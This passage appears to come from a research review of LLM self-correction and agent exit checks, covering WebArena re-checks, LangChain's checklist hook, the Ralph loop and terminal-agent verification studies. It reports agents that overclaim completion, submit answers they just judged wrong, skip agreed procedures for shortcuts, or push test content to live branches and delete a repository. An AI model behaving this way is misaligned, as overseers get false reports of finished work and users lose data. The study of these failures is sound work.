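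GPT-4 could also be too strict. Stechly and colleagues had it colour the points of a network so that no two linked points shared a colour. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, and the loop then replaced good solutions with worse ones. Self-critique cut the number of problems solved from 16 in 100 to 2. Asking GPT-4 the same question up to 15 times without criticism, and using a program to pick out a correct answer, solved 40. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from many guesses and a reliable checker. Their Blocksworld results only partly support this, since repeated guessing solved 68 problems and feedback naming the first error solved 87.

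*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), a reply to the planning studies, showed that the form of the self-check can make a large difference. The prompt told the model to go through the plan one action at a time, look up the action's conditions, verify that they held, and write down the resulting state. On Blocksworld, Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 49.8% to 89.3% when five such critiques voted on each plan.

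The researchers then removed parts of the prompt and tested it on a harder set of problems. A single critique with the full instructions raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5%. Accuracy fell to 74.4% without the rules of the puzzle, and to 64.0% when the three steps for each action were also removed. When the prompt asked only for a careful evaluation with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy was 57.5%, hardly better than with no critique. These results are some of the best early evidence that a detailed checklist works better than a general request to check. Wrong approvals were still the most common error.

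### Adding tools or training

*CRITIC* (2023) offers another response to the objection by having the model check its answer with outside tools, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, before revising it. The loop ends when the model judges the answer correct. Kamoi and colleagues list CRITIC among the successes when it uses tools and among the failures when it doesn't, including on mathematics.

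*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023) applies the idea to programs. The model runs its code, explains it in plain language, and uses the explanation and the results to find mistakes. Accuracy rose by up to 12% on two benchmarks with unit tests. On Spider, a set of database queries without unit tests, explanations raised accuracy by 2–3% overall and by 9% on the hardest problems. The tasks also differ, so only part of the gap may come from the tests.

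Studies of self-correction with tools also need a fair baseline. Kamoi and colleagues note that some allowed web search only during correction. The model might have done just as well if it had searched before its first answer.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, which trains a model to revise its answers well without outside feedback. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the trained model's accuracy rose by 4.4% between the first and second attempts. Before training, the model changed 15.8% of correct answers to wrong ones, and afterwards only 1.4%. The share of wrong answers it fixed rose less, from 9.5% to 14.5%. The model therefore learned in large part to leave correct answers alone. Later researchers have also tried forcing models to think longer and training them on a stronger model's checks.

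### Self-correction in newer models

Newer models can improve their answers without outside feedback on some tasks, so the title of the paper by Huang and colleagues is now too broad. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models or model families. The largest gains came on SAT problems, where the model must set variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. A solution is hard to find but easy to check clause by clause. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. Revision turned a correct answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases.

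On harder reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, revision made correct answers wrong in up to 13.25% of cases. Gemini Pro gained only about one point on each of these tests, perhaps because it already checks its reasoning before answering. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns and scored slightly worse. The study did not test whether spending the extra computation on several independent attempts would have worked better. Huang and colleagues had called for that comparison after finding that a majority vote over nine answers beat a debate between copies of a model, 88.2% to 83.0%.

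Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models, including some trained to reason at length. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. The change in accuracy is

(1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*,

where *a* is the share of first answers that are correct, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *h* the share of correct answers that it spoils. Revision therefore helps only if *r*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*).

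As models improve, this condition becomes harder to meet. Phi-4-reasoning-plus solved 1,220 of 1,319 school mathematics problems on the first attempt. To improve on that score, it had to repair wrong answers at more than 12 times the rate at which it spoiled correct ones. It repaired 27% of the wrong answers and spoiled 2.5% of the correct ones, a ratio of about 11, so it finished with four fewer correct answers. The test did not fully measure the model's abilities, because about half of its first attempts reached a limit on reasoning length.

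Other reasoning models gained, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which improved by 6.5 points on the same problems. Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model, gained the most on them, rising from 17.4% to 43.0%. That starting score is surprisingly low for this model, so the second pass may mostly have repaired a poor first attempt. Zhang also compared five ways of asking for a revision on yes-or-no reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy across 11 models, and more forceful requests to change the answer lowered it more.

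Longer reasoning is not a reliable fix either. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that small models that reasoned longer during self-correction were less accurate, in tests where they had been given the correct answer. Harder problems may cause both the longer reasoning and the errors.

These studies don't include the strongest models of late 2026, and they test answers to questions rather than long agent runs. An agent can also check its work by inspecting its environment, which most of the models in these studies could not do.

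### New information and second readings

Suppose the checklist for the export job includes checking that the program rejects a malformed date. The agent can reread its code or run the program with a malformed date. Rereading gives it another chance to notice a mistake, but relies on the same understanding that produced the code. Running the program can show the agent that this understanding is wrong. Either method satisfies the checklist item unless the item also requires the command's output.

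A second reading can still help if the agent's input already contains everything needed for the judgement and the agent works through it item by item. This was true of the Blocksworld plans and the SAT formulas. It is also true of many overclaims on OverclaimBench, which the agent could have caught by checking its own tool calls. But rereading could not reveal the nightly program that the export agent never opened.

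## Asking a web agent to check again before it stops

A web agent asked to check its work can reread its answer or open another page. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a request makes the agent more successful. Their exit check is very simple. When the agent reports that it has finished, the harness prompts it to think again and allows it to keep working.

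### The experiment

The tasks come from WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of an online shop, a shop's administration pages, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a map service. Shen and colleagues tested on 62 of its 812 tasks, drawn at random. Most WebArena tasks take around six steps and the limit was 30, so an agent that stopped early nearly always had steps left.

The agent was Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from early 2025. At each step it saw a screenshot and a text list of the page's elements, wrote some reasoning, and chose an action such as clicking, typing or going back. Giving an answer ended the run. The model's input included all past actions but only the three latest observations.

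The opening prompt already told the agent to answer only after completing every requirement. When the agent answered, the harness added a message asking it to pause, check the web page and think again. The agent could then return a final answer or continue the task. The wording varied in later checks, and one version asked what on the page supported or contradicted the answer.

After one re-check, the agent changed its action about 25% of the time. In one task, it had to change an address but stopped once it saw the desired address in the address book. When asked to check again, it wrote "I jumped to a conclusion prematurely" and decided to click the button for editing the address. In another run, it had estimated a driving time of 30 minutes. When asked to check again, it commented only that this "seems plausible with typical traffic conditions" and kept the answer.

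Averaged over three runs, one re-check raised the success rate from 23.8% to 26.1%. Several re-checks raised it to at least 28%, but it began to fall when there were too many. Success improved on most of the websites but dropped on the map tasks. Shen and colleagues suggest that repeated prompting confused the agent and led it to replace correct answers with wrong ones, much as in the older experiments on unaided self-correction. The harness may have made this worse, because an agent asked to justify its answer from the current page could no longer see a page it had read four steps earlier.

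### How much 62 tasks can show

The rise from 23.8% to 28% is worth about 2.6 tasks out of 62, and the gain from a single re-check about 1.4. Over three runs, that is roughly eight and four extra successes in 186 attempts. (These counts are approximate, because the published percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of successes in 186 attempts.)

For one run over *n* tasks with success rate *p*, the standard error is

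√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which is 5.4 percentage points here. A 95% interval around the starting rate therefore runs from about 13% to 34%. Three runs narrow it to 18–30% at best, and that assumes all 186 attempts were independent, which is unlikely when the same tasks come up three times. Either interval includes 28%. A task-by-task comparison would be more sensitive, since both versions of the agent attempted the same tasks, but Shen and colleagues report only averages. The results for single websites are weaker still. Each site has about a dozen of the 62 tasks on average, so one or two of them could account for the drop on maps.

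Shen and colleagues later applied the re-check to versions of the model saved at several stages of further training, and success rose for all of them. This makes the gain more believable, but the tests used the same small set of tasks.

Even taken at face value, one re-check has a modest effect. If the re-check never made a correct answer wrong, then by Zhang's formula it repaired only about 3% of failed runs. The agent changed its action far more often than that, so most changes either made no difference to the outcome or were cancelled out by harmful ones.

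### Acting more compared with thinking more

A re-check uses extra tokens, so Shen and colleagues compared it with two other ways of using them. The first is budget forcing, which makes a model reason for longer. In the original method, described in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the software suppresses the marker that ends the model's reasoning and can add "Wait" so that the model continues. Shen and colleagues imitated this with prompts such as "Wait, let me think deeper", up to four times before each action.

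The second control is majority voting. At every step the model proposed three, five or seven actions, and the harness carried out the most common one.

| Method, applied once | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 23.8% |
| Budget forcing | 24.8% |
| Majority voting | 25.0% |
| Re-check | 26.1% |
| Re-check and budget forcing | 26.3% |
| Re-check and majority voting | 27.4% |

When each method is applied once, the re-check beats voting by less than one task in 62. The gap is wider at larger token budgets. Budget forcing levelled off at around 26%, and voting gained the least although it used the most tokens. With the same number of tokens as the re-checks, budget forcing and voting each gained less than 3 points. Shen and colleagues say that the gains from different methods are not additive, but in the table, the gain from combining the re-check with voting is exactly the sum of their separate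 gains.

Both controls could have been stronger. Gemma 3 12B was not trained to reason at length, so it may not have benefited much from more thinking time. It changed its action in only 15% of cases after a forced wait, and mostly just reordered its subtasks. The other control, voting at every step, uses most of its tokens on easy decisions. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) describes a method that uses extra computation only where the votes are split.

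There is a good theoretical reason to expect acting to help where thinking doesn't. Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, base it on a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *O* everything the agent has been told or has observed, and *T* any further reasoning it writes. Since the model produces *T* from *O* alone,

I(*Y*; *O*, *T*) = I(*Y*; *O*),

where I measures how much the items after the semicolon reveal about *Y*. Further reasoning adds no information about the answer, while a new observation, such as the page behind a link, can add some. The theorem doesn't limit the quality of the result, as Li and Shi acknowledge. A second reading improved answers on the SAT formulas, for example, without adding any information.

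Li and Shi tested the argument on 15 hard programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. When the model sampled many programs and the tests were used to pick the best one, the share of tasks solved levelled off at 86.7%. When the model instead saw the test results and revised its program, it solved 100% of the tasks in all three repetitions with the same token budget. However, the failing tests showed the model the expected values, and its score was based on the same tests. An agent deciding whether to stop rarely has access to the grader's tests.

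The web experiment is less clear-cut, as the address example shows. The agent discovered its omission by rereading the word "change" in instructions it had from the beginning, though it needed further actions to complete the task. Some of the gain from re-checks may therefore come from a second reading, and some from new pages. Shen and colleagues did not include an agent that could revise its answer but not take further actions, which would have helped to separate the two.

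They did test something close to a self-audit checklist. A longer prompt told the agent, at every step, to summarize the page, keep a list of subtasks and cross off the finished ones, verify what it had entered, consider going back, and weigh several candidate actions. The agent succeeded on 23.3% of tasks with this prompt and 23.8% with the ordinary one. The checklist was part of each step, whereas the re-check came after the agent had committed itself and gave it another turn. That could explain why only the re-check helped, although the difference between them is again under two tasks.

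### TTI: training with a growing step limit

A re-check acts only at the end of a run, and cannot teach an agent to abandon a poor search halfway through. Shen and colleagues therefore trained agents to make better use of long runs. They began with a simple form of reinforcement learning called filtered behavior cloning, in which the model attempts many tasks and learns to repeat the actions from its successful attempts. It maximizes the average of

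*R* · Σₜ log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ),

where *R* is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 otherwise, and π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the probability that the model gives to the action it took at step *t*, given what it had seen by then.

The result depended on the step limit during training. With a limit of 5, every successful attempt was short. The agent learned quickly, then got worse, and in testing it often stopped too early even though it was allowed 30 steps. This supports the idea that agents stop early because they learned from short runs. With a limit of 20, successful attempts contained many wasted steps, and the method rewards every action in a successful attempt equally, so the agent at first learned to go back or try random links, and it improved slowly.

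TTI, short for Test-Time Interaction, starts with a low limit and raises it:

1. A model explores websites and writes practice tasks. Shen and colleagues generated 128,000 for real websites and 11,000 for WebArena's copies.
2. In each round, the agent attempts 512 of these tasks within the current step limit.
3. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, looks at the actions and screenshots and decides which attempts succeeded. Its verdicts matched WebArena's own grader 88.9% of the time.
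4. The agent trains on 512 successful attempts, with recent ones more likely to be included.
5. The limit rises, and the next round begins. In the large experiments it was 10 in the first round, 20 in the next two, and 30 from then on.

TTI rewards the agent only for success, unlike some methods covered later, which reward exploration. It allows longer successful attempts into the training data once the agent has learned the basic skills. In a smaller trial on the 62 tasks, raising the step limit in large jumps (10, 20, 30) gave a success rate of 32.3%, and raising it by one step per round gave 29.5%.

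Shen and colleagues then tested the method on all of WebArena and on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites.

| Training of Gemma 3 12B | WebVoyager, 427 tasks | WebArena, 812 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed limit of 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Fixed limit of 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| TTI | 64.8% | 26.1% |

These larger tests are stronger evidence than the re-check experiment, though TTI's lead over the 10-step agent on WebArena is only 2.3 points. On WebVoyager, the agent trained with a fixed limit of 30 steps did worse than the untrained agent because it explored aimlessly. The TTI agent's runs got shorter at first, then longer as the limit rose. In the longer runs, it went back and started new searches more often but wrote less reasoning at each step.

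In one task, the agent had to find an apple pie recipe with at least 4 stars and more than 50 reviews, and report the highest temperature in the directions. Early in training, it kept retrying the first recipe it found. The fully trained agent left one recipe because it could not close a pop-up and another because the recipe had no temperature, then returned to the list and found one that met every condition.

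Exploration also hurt performance on some sites. The TTI agent solved 48.3% of the tasks on Amazon and 45.2% on GitHub, compared with 74.1% and 70.9% for the agent trained with a limit of 10. It sometimes left a site to search the web when the site's own filters would have worked better. The training also did not reliably teach it to check its answer. When asked for a GitHub project created in 2022, it chose one, wrote that "it was created in 2021, not 2022", and submitted it anyway, much as the research agents delivered reports they had just criticised.

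Adding re-checks still helped the trained agent slightly, but less than it had early in training, when the agent was more likely to stop too soon.

### Tests with newer models

Web agents still leave work unfinished, even with models far stronger than Gemma 3 12B. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) sorted 102 failed GPT 5.5 runs by their main cause. Premature answers accounted for 13 failures, unfinished exploration for 13, and incomplete forms or edits for 8. In the largest group, 32 runs, the agent scrolled back and forth, and an exit check can't help an agent that never tries to stop. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a harder benchmark, also reports agents that prepared a record without saving it or created a file without putting it where the task required.

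Some developers have built the check into the agent. In *WebChallenger* (2026), when the agent chooses to end the task, another model call compares the instruction with the history of the run. If the verdict is that work remains, the agent must choose a different action.

The closest large repetition of the re-check experiment is by Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*. Whenever an agent tried to finish, the harness told it to verify its reasoning, consider alternatives and search for missing information. This continued until the agent's input reached a set size, when the harness demanded an answer. The five models date from 2025 but are much larger than Gemma 3 12B. Their average success rates were:

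| Kind of task | 64,000 tokens | 80,000 | 96,000 | 112,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 14.3% | 17.8% | 17.0% | 20.0% | 19.3% |
| Coding | 13.9% | 16.2% | 19.5% | 17.5% | 15.3% |
| Tool use | 45.3% | 41.3% | 42.4% | 39.1% | 36.5% |

The early gains in search and coding are weak evidence that the message helped, because the larger budget also gave the agents more room to do the task. Tool descriptions took up much of the 64,000 tokens. In *SWE-Master* (2026), coding agents improved when their limit rose from 25 to 150 turns, with no re-check involved. The decline on tool-use tasks is more informative. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 48.9% to 30.3% on tasks such as customer service, where an unnecessary action can undo a correct result. Unlike the agent in the original experiment, these agents could not end the run by confirming their answer. Having them summarize their progress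 before continuing did not prevent the decline.

A standing instruction to check has also failed to help. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) added a line telling agents to check briefly, after every tool call, that the result was what they expected. The rates at which two models of one family detected faults changed by 0.6 and 2.5 points, well within chance.

In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) report the most direct test of an exit check on a 2026 model. They ran GPT-5.6 Terra on 30 command-line tasks, twice under each condition. It passed 31 of 60 attempts without a check, 27 with a general instruction to verify its work before stopping, and 30 with a request to reconsider its solution. The sample is too small to show that these messages did harm, but the results show no sign of the gain that Shen and colleagues found. The difference in model or in the kind of task could explain this.

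Specific messages did better. Agarwal and Jain studied earlier failures and wrote rules that trigger in risky situations and send the agent instructions for handling them. On the 14 tasks the rules covered, the agent passed 17 of 28 attempts, up from 11. General review text sent at the same moments produced 10 passes, so the interruption alone did not help. The difference between specific and general text is large but uncertain (25 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 7 to 46). The rules also came from failures on the same pool of tasks, and both researchers are cofounders of the company that makes the software for running the rules.

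In one of these tasks, the agent had to leave a server running. It started the server inside its own terminal session, confirmed that the server responded, and stopped. The session then closed, which shut down the server. The specific message was an instruction to start the server in a separate session and test it with a later command. An agent told only to verify its work could repeat its first test, get the same correct response, and stop without fixing the problem.

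## A checklist at the exit of LangChain's coding agent

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, found that its own coding agent often stopped without running a test, unlike the agent in the server example. In the most common failure, which Trivedy (2026) describes in *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*, the agent wrote a solution, re-read its code, decided that it looked fine, and stopped.

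Agents built on other models also test rarely. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, found that after editing a file, seven coding models ran a recognizable checking command before the next edit or the end of the run in only 6–14% of cases. That figure exaggerates the problem, because a programmer may sensibly make several edits before running a test.

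### The instructions and the hook

LangChain's engineers first added a procedure to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every run:

1. **Plan:** read the task, look through the existing code, and decide how to verify the solution.
2. **Build:** write the solution, along with tests for both ordinary and unusual inputs.
3. **Verify:** run the tests, read the full output, and compare the result with the task text instead of with the code.
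4. **Fix:** analyze any errors, return to the original task, and correct them.

The third step sends the agent back to the task text because an agent that has misread the task can repeat the mistake in both its code and its own tests.

The engineers then added an exit check named `PreCompletionChecklistMiddleware`. When the agent tries to stop, the harness intercepts the exit and reminds the agent to verify its work against the task. As Trivedy describes it, the hook only delivers this reminder, and the agent still does the checking and decides when it has checked enough.

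### The Ralph Wiggum loop

Trivedy compares the hook to the "Ralph Wiggum loop", a technique that the developer Geoffrey Huntley created and named after a character in *The Simpsons*. According to DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles*, Huntley's original example, from July 2025, was a bare shell-script loop that repeatedly runs the agent. The loop continues until the output passes a check by a test or another program.

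Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a plugin for Claude Code, uses a hook that blocks the agent whenever it tries to end the session and sends the original prompt again. The edited files and their history remain, so the agent can build on its earlier work. The loop ends when the agent writes an agreed phrase, such as "DONE", or reaches a set number of rounds.

LangChain's hook prompts the agent to check its work, while the Ralph loop gives it the whole task again. The agreed completion phrase is a weak point, because an agent that would stop too early can also write "DONE" too early. Greenblatt's agent did much the same when it wrote the required sentence saying it had thoroughly completed its task. Anthropic recommends the Ralph plugin for projects with clear success criteria and automated tests. In *Self-Improving Coding Agents*, Osmani describes a version that splits the project into many small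 tasks for the agent to do one at a time, which leaves less for it to overlook in each round.

### A checklist for one task

Trivedy does not give the wording of LangChain's reminder. A checklist for the export job from the first section could contain either kind of item below.

| Requirement | Item the agent can simply tick | Item that demands evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Export orders since a date | "The date option works." | Run an export starting on a day that has orders, and show the first rows. |
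| Reject a malformed date | "Invalid dates are handled." | Run the export with the date 2026-13-45 and show the error message. |
| Test both behaviours | "I wrote the tests." | Run the tests after the last edit, show the output, and name the test for each behaviour. |
| Describe the option in the manual | "The manual is up to date." | Search the manual for the option's name and show the lines found. |
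| Break nothing else | "Nothing else is affected." | Search the code for every use of the export function and list the files. |

An agent that re-read its code and found it fine could honestly tick every item in the middle column. It must run commands to satisfy the right-hand column, and the harness can check the log for them. The first command would expose a filter that drops orders placed on the start date. The last would lead the agent to the nightly program that depends on the export function, but only because somebody thought to include that command in the checklist.

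The checklist in *KISS Sorcar* (2026), a coding assistant, contains both kinds of item. Before calling `finish`, the agent must re-read every file it changed, compare the user's requirements with what it delivered, and delete its temporary files. It must then list the temporary folder to confirm they are gone. The cleanup item therefore requires evidence, but the agent can rely on its own judgement for the more important comparison with the user's requirements. The agent must also keep working if any check fails, because the model might otherwise dismiss a failure as minor.

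Even real evidence can fail to show that a task is complete. After a reminder to check, one agent in the tests by Zhang and colleagues confirmed that its document compiled but overlooked its own word substitutions, which the task did not allow. Another showed that its rewritten database query gave the right output but missed the requirement on running time. Correct verdicts can also come with factual errors. In one test in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026), all 122 verdicts were correct, yet 16 responses misreported facts. A checklist item therefore has to specify which result counts as evidence for which requirement.

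### Why the score does not measure the checklist

LangChain tested its agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The agent used GPT-5.2-Codex throughout, and its score rose from 52.8% to 66.5%, or about twelve more tasks. This moved it from just outside the top 30 on the public leaderboard into the top 5.

However, the engineers had changed much more than the checklist. They made the harness give the agent a map of the folders and available tools at the start of each run. They added instructions to follow file paths exactly, because automated tests would grade the work. They also made the harness warn the agent when time was running short and suggest a new approach when it had edited the same file many times.

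Changing the model's reasoning setting could also shift the score by almost ten points. With the highest setting throughout, the agent often ran out of time and scored 53.9%, compared with 63.6% at the next setting down. The final version scored 66.5%, using the highest setting for planning and verification and the lower one in between. Trivedy does not say which setting produced the original 52.8%.

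LangChain also tuned the harness on the benchmark it used for the final score. Its engineers had agents analyze the failed runs, changed the harness in response, and ran the benchmark again. Trivedy warns against changes that fit only one task, but reports no results on tasks the harness wasn't tuned on. Some of the twelve-task gain may come from fitting the harness to Terminal-Bench rather than from better checking. LangChain has a commercial interest in the result because it sells LangSmith, which recorded the runs for analysis.

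### PRVR: planning, delivery and retrying

Chen and Arifuzzaman (2026), in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, tried to work out which part of a similar procedure helps. They tested their harness, PRVR (Plan-Run-Verify-Resolve), on preparing raw data for analysis. The data contain hidden hazards. For example, one file lists all the companies in a stock index on a given date in a single cell. An agent that reads only the first name in each cell produces a normal-looking table that follows one company instead of the whole index.

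The harness works in four steps:

1. **Plan:** the model reads the task and writes down the goals, the likely input files, and the topics that the answer should cover.
2. **Run:** the agent does the work with this plan in its instructions, but may depart from the plan if the data contradict it.
3. **Verify:** the model reviews the submitted answer, and a program checks the format of each file. If the program finds a fault, the answer fails whatever the model thinks.
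4. **Resolve:** if the answer fails, the agent receives corrections and tries again, or the harness refers the task to a human.

Chen and Arifuzzaman ran Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without PRVR on 39 combinations of task and prompt, three times each. A program graded whether the values were right and whether the agent had warned of the hazards. The average score rose from 0.71 to 0.90, and the share of relevant hazards reported rose from 74% to 90%. They then divided up the gain in score:

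| Source | Change in score | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Better first attempt after planning | +0.103 | 57% |
| More tolerant reading of the submitted answer | +0.087 | 48% |
| Retry after a failed check | +0.011 | 6% |
| Tasks that got worse | −0.019 | −10% |

The second row reflects a formatting fix rather than checking. In 22 of 147 runs without PRVR, the agent wrapped an otherwise acceptable answer in an extra layer of formatting, which PRVR removes, and the ordinary harness rejected it. Chen and Arifuzzaman could regrade only about 30% of the failed submissions, so they estimate that this fix accounts for anywhere from 14% to 71% of the gain.

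The estimate for planning is therefore uncertain too. It comes from studying the transcripts, which is weaker evidence than running the agent without the planning step. PRVR also failed to help two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But the plan made the model write down what the answer should cover while there was still time to act on it. People often leave that job to a final checklist.

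The small gain from retrying is evidence against ending a run with self-critique, as were the earlier studies of unaided self-correction. It is weaker evidence against an exit check that makes the agent run tests, because PRVR's reviewing model saw the answer and the format report but no new test of the data. Chen and Arifuzzaman suggest running small checks on the output files during the review.

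### Controlled tests of exit checks

Zhang and colleagues made the comparison that LangChain's report lacks. They took about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix real problems in open-source programs. Seven models attempted each task three times under each of 17 ways of organizing verification. These are some of the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

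| Intervention | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Verification instruction in the system prompt | +3.3 | +3.9 |
| At exit: inspect your changes | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| At exit: run the work and check it | +2.6 | −0.5 |
| At exit: completion rejected, keep working | +4.0 | +5.3 |
| Rejection sent earlier, leaving time for repairs | +6.0 | +6.2 |

Each average covers roughly 600 attempts at the same few tasks, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The results also varied widely between models. Asking Qwen3.7-Max to run and check its work raised its score by 10.7 points on Terminal-Bench but lowered it by 5.7 on SWE-bench, so the same exit check can evidently help a model on one kind of work and hurt it on another.

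That request is also the closest to LangChain's hook. If LangChain's agent had gained the average amounts on Terminal-Bench, its new instructions and hook would together account for about 6 of the 13.7 points. This estimate is rough because the models and many harness details differ.

The rejections worked better but raised the cost of a run by roughly half to three quarters. After a rejection phrased as a user's message, agents typically took 12 to 19 further steps, compared with 4 to 6 after a request to inspect their changes. They also changed files in 86 to 96% of these runs. This helps when the work contains a mistake. For example, one agent had written a search pattern for dates in a log. After the rejection, it found that the pattern missed dates placed before the network address, and fixed it.

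But an agent told that its work is unfinished may damage work it had already completed. In a task about publishing a website from several branches of a repository, one agent responded to an exit check by pushing test content to the live branches, left it there, and failed. Another agent, which had only a verification instruction in its prompt, deleted the repository to prepare for a further test and lost part of the working setup. A checklist that includes tests should therefore also include restoring whatever the tests changed.

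Zhang and colleagues advise against self-checking at the exit, because review by a separate model produced at least as large a gain for less money. The instruction in the system prompt changed costs by less than 10%.

The wording of the check also matters, because agents did not reliably work out the needed step from a general request. Agarwal and Jain recorded whether agents took the specific step that each risky situation called for, such as searching the final log for a particular warning. Without any message, the agents took it in 11 of 24 attempts. A general request to verify raised this to 14, while an instruction that named the step raised it to 22. Only 12 of those 22 attempts passed. In one task, the agent made the required comparison both times but failed because it could not write the program the task needed.

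*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports a related result from tests with two Qwen models. Some agents saw only a checklist of the task's state, while others also received a directive. The agents with the directive did better, and the improvement came from the instruction itself. An agent can see from a checklist that something is missing and still not act on it.

### Steps that agents agree to and skip

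A checklist also depends on the agent carrying out the steps it accepts. Shin (2026) tested this in *The Compliance Gap* with 2,031 sessions, mostly using six models from 2024 and 2025. In the main experiment, agents had to check 50 files by reading each one individually, but they also had a batch tool that processed many files at once. With the plainest prompt, the six models did not follow the procedure in any of 60 sessions. In all ten of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure but used the batch tool.

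The 0% compliance rate depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Shin summarizes the plainest prompt as "check these files", which may have been a weaker order than the others. When the prompt explicitly forbade reading in batches, compliance rose to 90–100% for four of the models, but stayed at 0% for GPT-4o and reached only 10% for Llama 3.3. In another experiment, Shin removed the batch tool, and average compliance rose from 0% to about 75%. Many of these agents could follow the procedure but skipped steps when a shortcut was available and not forbidden.

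In another task, agents had to scan records for personal data, mask it, and then analyze the records. They followed this order in only 4% of sessions even though they had no batch tool, so a shortcut does not fully explain the failures. When the task was to record a reason for each decision, compliance was 97%. Shin argues that training rewards helpful-looking text and ignores the steps behind it, so models write the explanations and skip the masking. The results fit this explanation, but Shin did not examine how the models were trained. The paper's mathematical argument shows that a reward based only on text cannot penalize a skipped step, but it does not show that such a reward causes models to skip steps.

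Newer models do respond to reminders. In the Terminal-Bench runs by Zhang and colleagues, agents ran a command within two turns of 90–97% of the reminders sent as user messages after an edit. But an agent can run a command without carrying out the step on the list, as the agent that only compiled its document did.

Shin also tested whether people can spot a skipped step from the agent's written answer. Nine raters judged 29 pairs of sessions without seeing the tool calls. By majority vote, they recognized none of the 15 sessions in which the agent had followed the procedure. Language models given the same text averaged 40–53% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. A program that read the tool-call log was right at least 95% of the time on a simpler yes-or-no version of the task.

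An exit hook can also read that log. In the export job, it could block the `finish` call if no test command followed the last edit, and return a message naming the missing step. Shin's results suggest such a message would often work. In all 30 sessions tested, agents that had skipped the procedure followed it after a single correction.

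## How many errors ten terminal agents found in their own work

A log can show that an agent ran a test, but not that the test could have exposed a mistake. Measuring this requires knowing whether the work was correct when the agent checked it, which Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) determined for ten agents in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* The agents almost always checked their work, but their first checks exposed an error in only 61% of the wrong solutions. They then repaired only about half of the solutions with exposed errors.

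### Grading the first complete attempt

Each agent attempted each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 three times, using a simple harness called Terminus-2. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and six Qwen models. LangChain used version 2.0 of the benchmark. According to Harbor, the platform that hosts it, version 2.1 changes 26 tasks to fix bugs, adjust time limits and make it harder to pass the tests by cheating.

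Luo and colleagues analyzed each run in four steps:

1. Three judge models read the record of the run and mark the first candidate solution, meaning the first complete result that the agent could submit for grading. A plan or a partial draft does not count, but a complete program with a bug does.
2. The judges label the agent's first round of checks on that candidate, up to the first repair. The label is "error" if any output shows a fault, "no error" if the checks give only the expected results, and "unresolved" if they give no usable result, for example because they time out.
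3. A program repeats the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment, stops as soon as the candidate is complete, and runs the official grader on it. The agent never sees this grade.
4. The researchers compare the candidate's grade with the label and with the grade of the final solution.

In one run, GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* in Coq, a language for computer-checked proofs. Its first candidate was a proof with no gaps. The agent then compiled the file, read the error message, corrected the faulty step, compiled again and stopped. The grader later rejected the first candidate, but the final proof passed, so this run counts as a wrong candidate, a detected error and a successful repair.

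Of the 2,669 runs, 107 (4%) never reached a complete candidate solution. So agents on this benchmark rarely stopped with an obviously partial solution, and most failures were solutions that looked complete but were wrong. The grader returned a valid result for 2,498 candidates.

The judges' labels are less certain than the grades. On 20 runs whose labels a person had corrected, the three judges were right 77–87% of the time. All three agreed on the candidate's exact position in 74% of runs, and a majority vote settled both the position and the check labels in 96%.

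### Detection and repair

The averages below give each of the ten models equal weight.

| Measure | Average | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidates that were correct | 31.9% | 49.2% | 12.0% |
| Candidates that the agent checked | 99.5% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Wrong candidates in which the check showed an error (detection) | 61.4% | 49.6% | 69.8% |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired (repair) | 49.4% | 75.5% | 23.7% |
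| Correct candidates that passed the check | 90.3% | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Candidates with an apparent error that were really wrong | 92.7% | 86.9% | 98.7% |
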